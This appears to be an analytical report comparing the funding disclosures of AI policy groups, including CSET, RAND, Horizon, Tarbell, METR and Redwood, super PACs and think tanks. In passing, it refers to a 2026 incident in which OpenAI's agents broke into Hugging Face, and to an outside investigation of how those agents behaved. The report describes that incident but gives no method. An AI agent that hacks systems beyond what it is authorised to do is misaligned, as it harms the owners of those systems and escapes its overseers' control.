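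CSET's conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with its employees. Staff must tell their managers about outside interests, CSET keeps an internal register, and managers may add a disclosure to a report where they think it appropriate. The policy does not require reports to name the center's donors, so whether a report does so depends on the practice for each publication.

Open Philanthropy's write-up of the launch grant is some of the best evidence on CSET's independence, because it dates from the years when the funder still published its doubts. Open Philanthropy worried that CSET could draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful regulation, but believed the center shared its caution. It also warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, the founding director, left. Helen Toner, a member of the founding team, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

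Murdick had replaced Matheny by the time CSET announced the larger grant, so any reconsideration of the funding led to an increase. None of this suggests that Open Philanthropy tells CSET what to write. It chose people whose outlook it already liked, and a funder that does this has little need to give them instructions. Baker's claim of full discretion and the critics' claim that the money has shaped the field could therefore both be true.

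RAND, another think tank, made a similar claim of independence in a more awkward situation. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for work on AI risks, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a philanthropic network. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, that it was not a RAND report, and that recipients should keep it "off the public internet." A RAND spokesperson told Politico that the document was not yet final and that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. That may well be true, but a grants database is little help when the advice is private, because outsiders do not know there is anything to look up.

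### The Center for AI Safety

Politico's report mentions the Center for AI Safety only briefly. Open Philanthropy gave the center $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before it organized its statement on extinction risk. Politico quoted nobody from the center, so the report includes no claim from the center about its disclosure or independence. Horizon's fundraising policy and CSET's donor list describe only those organizations' practices, so they don't show the center's position.

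The statement's influence came from its signatories, whose names were public. Readers could judge their expertise without knowing who funded the organizer, so the missing funding information matters less here than it would in a policy paper by an unfamiliar author. The grant matters more when the center itself gives advice on legislation. Its sister advocacy group does not have to name its donors, and a lawmaker could not learn who was paying for the lobbying from the funder's database entry for a grant to the research charity.

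### A funding note at NBC

Journalism is a harder test of disclosure in context, because few readers will look up who paid a reporter. In late 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. The story's author was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. One of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of AI and appeared in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, and that NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

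The Future of Life Institute is a minor donor to Tarbell. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a profile built from public grant records, attributes $150,000 to the institute, or about 1% of Tarbell's recorded funding, and $23.1 million, or 89%, to Coefficient Giving. Those totals run to September 2026, so the split may have been different when NBC published its story. Readers would learn much more about who funds Tarbell from the name of its main funder, though NBC had good reason to mention the institute, which was in the story.

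Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the organization kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directed coverage. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the funder had "no involvement in coverage decisions." Tani found some support for both claims of independence. The fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors, and some have written positively about AI or critically about Anthropic.

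Crosson also had a point that OpenAI objected to the payment, not the facts. But neither reply explains why the original story lacked a funding note, and NBC could add one without withdrawing anything. Tani needed only one parenthesis to tell readers that Semafor, the news site he works for, had briefly had a Tarbell fellow.

More editors will soon face this choice. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell plans to spend the $10 million by the end of 2027, including on grants to newsrooms. Tarbell could require a short funding note as a condition of each grant without affecting anyone's editorial independence.

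### Who pays for an independent inquiry

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how its agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called them "independent research firms." They were independent of OpenAI in the usual sense, but Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it.

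Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were frank about their relationship with OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They said they took no payment from the company but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The opening pages, which contain these disclosures, do not mention the philanthropic funders behind METR and Redwood.

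One of the three, Ajeya Cotra of METR, had another connection to the funder. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, introduced her on its podcast as a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy who had led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. Redwood's $36 million grant came from the same program in November 2025. This shows how small the field is, and that an investigator can be independent of the company being investigated and still have close ties to the funder. It is not evidence that Cotra was involved in the grant or that the grant influenced the findings.

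METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't mitigate in its assessments of companies. It might reasonably decide that a partner organization's charitable funding is not a conflict. The reason to mention it is the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit. A funder with a stake in a competitor might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, while investigators who need OpenAI's cooperation might go easy on it.

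Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defended the arrangement in his interview with Smith. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported his argument that philanthropy has a natural role in building guardrails for AI because government moves more slowly, and that "you don't necessarily want" the AI companies "regulating themselves." He also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

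That last remark is a claim of independence. The rest is a good argument for having philanthropists pay for such investigations, since the obvious alternative was for OpenAI to pay the people investigating it. But it doesn't justify leaving Coefficient Giving out of the report's opening account of its terms, which mentions OpenAI's free credits and could have named the philanthropist in one more sentence.

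## How disclosure by industry-funded groups compares

Some groups on the other side of the AI debate disclose even less than Horizon, CSET and METR, which could make the gaps in those three organizations' disclosures look less serious. But a fair comparison has to match organizations of the same legal type. The law requires super PACs to name their donors but generally doesn't require think tanks to, so comparing a pro-safety think tank with an industry super PAC would mostly reflect that legal difference.

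### Super PACs and the nonprofits behind them

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the largest super PAC network opposing strict AI regulation. Its donors are easy to find. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC filings, shows that the lead committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Perplex AI, an affiliate of the AI company Perplexity, gave $100,000. These five donors account for more than 99% of the money.

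Its main rival is Public First, a network of three super PACs that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and a third committee, also called Public First, has mostly passed money to the other two. All three are tied to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that does not name its donors.

Public First Action supplies most of the network's election money. By the end of September 2026, it had given $15.4 million of the $20.74 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised, according to Transformer. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) attributes about $7.9 million of the Republican committee's $8.41 million to it. The third committee relied much more on named people, with only $1 million of its $4.91 million coming from Public First Action, according to Transformer. Excluding transfers among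 the three committees, Public First Action provided about $24.3 million, or 82% of what they raised.

Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, and it is known because it announced its gifts. Anthropic (2026) said the gifts totaled $40 million and could not be used to influence elections. If the group has kept to that condition, all of the $24.3 million came from other, unnamed donors. Anthropic's gifts could still help the campaigns indirectly by paying for the group's educational work, which would leave more of the other donors' money for elections.

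Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* put this anonymous election money at $5.5 million or more in an earlier count. Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC under his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is legal and common in Washington, but Leading the Future's committees did not use a nonprofit to hide their donors, so the industry's network is clearly more open on this measure.

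The difference affected voters in New York's 12th congressional district, where the two networks fought over Alex Bores, a Democrat who supports AI regulation. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race. Voters could trace the advertisements against him from a committee called Think Big to Leading the Future, and from there to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The advertisements for him came mostly from Jobs and Democracy PAC, and voters could trace those only as far as Public First Action.

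Donors who work at AI companies have a reasonable argument for privacy, since an OpenAI engineer may not want Brockman, the company's president, to know that they are paying to oppose him. But *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a pro-safety super PAC that names its donors. So pro-safety groups can raise election money openly, though this sum is tiny next to Public First Action's.

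Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The staff could object because his giving had been disclosed, but nobody can put similar pressure on the donors behind Public First Action.

The industry's political spending is still not fully transparent. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is roughly $65 million more than the lead committee had disclosed. Some of the difference may be pledges, like the one Brockman withdrew. Some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) group whose funding Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists as "undisclosed." Leading the Future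 is one of the group's funders, but the group does not have to name any others.

A donor's name can also fail to show who is behind a gift. The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the super PAC. But one of the super PAC's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say," according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The network's spending is also in dispute. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes an FEC complaint alleging that two of the network's committees hid their real suppliers by making nearly all their payments to shell companies. This allegation does not cast doubt on the list of donors.

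Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, is a better match for Public First Action because both are 501(c)(4) groups. Its donors are unknown. It pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms, but *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) found that the money never appeared and that the group's super PAC dissolved without raising or spending anything. Trade associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, can also keep their funders private. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) concludes that companies' true election spending is therefore unknown and higher than the reported totals.

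The best-known estimate of the industry's spending combines money from supporters and opponents of tighter AI rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. It counts Anthropic among these donors. If the total includes both of Anthropic's gifts, about 22% of it went to a group that campaigns for tighter rules, under a condition that kept the money out of elections. The $180 million is a fair measure of the industry's political giving, but not of its spending against regulation.

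It is unclear how much any of this reflects on Coefficient Giving. Neither it nor Moskovitz and Tuna appear among the top donors to the three Public First super PACs. If the Coefficient Giving Action Fund gave to Public First Action in 2026, the fund would have to list the grant on its tax return, but probably not before 2027.

### Think tanks that take company money

Among research and advocacy groups, nearly all donor disclosure is voluntary, and the quality varies widely.

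The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, discloses its funding fairly well. CDT's *Financials* breaks down its 2024 income of $10.5 million by source. Foundations provided 56% and corporations 24%, with the rest coming from events, individuals and other sources. It also groups donors into bands by the size of their gifts. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Five of the bands include an anonymous entry. Like CSET, CDT says its supporters have no influence over its work.

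The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, discloses much less. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, plus one anonymous donor. But the list is alphabetical and gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell a company that gave $11,000 from one that gave $1 million, or whether ITIF depends on any of them.

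Both organizations cite good ratings from the charity evaluators Candid and Charity Navigator, and ITIF mentions a "seal of transparency" from Candid. If a think tank can earn that seal without saying how much any donor gave, the seal is little help in finding out who pays for its research.

Two other think tanks have disclosure rules that CSET and Horizon could copy. Brookings (2026) does not allow companies, corporate foundations or governments to give anonymously, though it considers requests for anonymity from other donors. It listed Amazon and Google.org in the $500,000 to $999,999 band for the second half of 2025. The Niskanen Center (2025) gives the exact amount of each grant, its start and end dates, and the department it supports. One entry is a $300,000 gift from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures marked "C4," apparently for the kind of advocacy a 501(c)(4) group does. The law would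 let the Niskanen Center keep that donor private, so its decision to name the donor is good evidence against the claim that advocacy groups can't reasonably name their funders.

### Congressional fellowships

Horizon and its funder cite TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science as precedents. Both are older programs that also place technical experts in congressional offices. They show that outside funding for fellows is an established practice, which answers people who think Horizon invented something improper but doesn't answer Skaggs, who wanted to know where the fellows come from. The comparison would defend Horizon's disclosure only if the older programs told their host offices less about their donors than Horizon does.

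The law does not require more disclosure from the older programs than from Horizon. Even an accurate donor list can omit the original source of a donor's money. CDT's page, for example, lists Horizon among the donors that gave at least $50,000, perhaps to support a fellow at CDT, but does not disclose that Horizon got much of its own money from Open Philanthropy.

### The groups side by side

The table covers what each body's donors or filings reveal about its funding. "Choice" means that the law did not require the disclosure.

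| Body | Legal type | Are donors named? | Are amounts given? | Law or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Yes | Exact | Law |
| Public First's three committees | Super PACs | Yes, but 82% of the money came from Public First Action | Exact | Law |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | No, though Anthropic named itself | Only Anthropic's | Choice, by the donor |
| Build American AI and Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | No | No | Neither |
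| CDT | Charity | Most | In bands, with income by source | Choice |
| ITIF | Charity | All but one of those above $10,000 | No | Choice |
| Brookings | Charity | Companies always, others usually | In bands | Choice |
| Niskanen Center | Charity | Yes | Exact | Choice |
| CSET | Part of a university | Most | In bands, and exact in its main funder's database | Choice |
| Horizon | Charity | Some, through payers' filings | Exact for those payments | Law, and the funder's choice |

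The defence is reasonably strong for think tanks. CSET's donor page is about as informative as those of CDT and Brookings and more informative than ITIF's, and Open Philanthropy's database adds the exact size of the foundation's grants. The foundation's tax returns are a further backup, so the public could still find most of the grants from CSET's largest donor if CSET took down its page. Company money usually lacks this backup. An ordinary company does not publish a Form 990-PF, so outsiders would have no general way to discover a direct gift from Alphabet to ITIF if ITIF took down its page.

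The defence fails for election spending, at least as a claim about the whole AI safety movement. Donors to pro-safety campaigns had the same choice as Andreessen and Brockman, and they gave most of their money through a group that does not name its donors.

### Open records and the charge of coordination

Some critics object that the comparison is irrelevant because one set of donors and friends is behind what looks like a broad movement, and publishing the grants would not change that. Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has attacked AI companies' calls for a government-coordinated slowdown as "regulatory capture," meaning the companies would get rules that suit them.

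The Stanford Review, a Stanford University student newspaper, made the most detailed case. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build public support for a slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in. He focused on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations and an account on an effective altruism forum, and he linked Encode to it through the supporters Encode names on its own website.

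Most of this evidence was public because the groups had published it or the law had made it public. For example, Wang learned from the Forecasting Research Institute's transparency page that Coefficient Giving provides most of the institute's money. As with Weiss-Blatt's map, disclosure made the criticism possible. But disclosure doesn't refute Wang's charge, because groups can coordinate in secret even when their funding is public.

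Wang's evidence doesn't establish coordination either. Shared funders and old jobs show that these people know one another and probably agree about AI. To show that they planned the campaign in advance, he would need something like messages, meeting notes or a grant agreement from before the break-in. He also overstates Anthropic's role when he says it primarily funds Public First Action. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic gave its second $20 million after that, so the company's share was at most about 40%.

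Sacks also has a network by Wang's standard. Two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he founded, and Hashim noted that the group has repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture. Craft said that it was not a donor and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. That may fully explain the connection, but outsiders can't check because the group keeps its donors secret, whereas they can check far more about Coefficient Giving. Sacks's complaint could still be right, but it would be more persuasive if the group he endorsed published its donors.

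The usual reply to these critics is that company money is worse because the donor stands to profit. Campaign Legal Center argues that people with a financial stake in AI want the industry to keep growing and have made favourable policy a priority. Nvidia, a chip company, can earn more if export rules loosen, while a charitable foundation that pays for research on those rules usually gains nothing from the result.

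But there are commercial interests on both sides. By the end of September, named people had given $3.9 million to the Public First super PAC. About $3.2 million of that came from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of seeking policies that would help its business, though the company's proposals would let governments slow or block risky models, including its own. Levine and Politico's experts disagreed about whether strict rules would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals, and the donor lists can't show who is right. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic raises a similar but weaker suspicion about Coefficient Giving.

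A company's interest has the advantage of being obvious to readers. A Senate aide who sees Nvidia's name on a paper about chip exports can guess what Nvidia wants. The same aide can infer almost nothing from the name Coefficient Giving, so a useful funding note would also need a few words on what the funder hopes to achieve.
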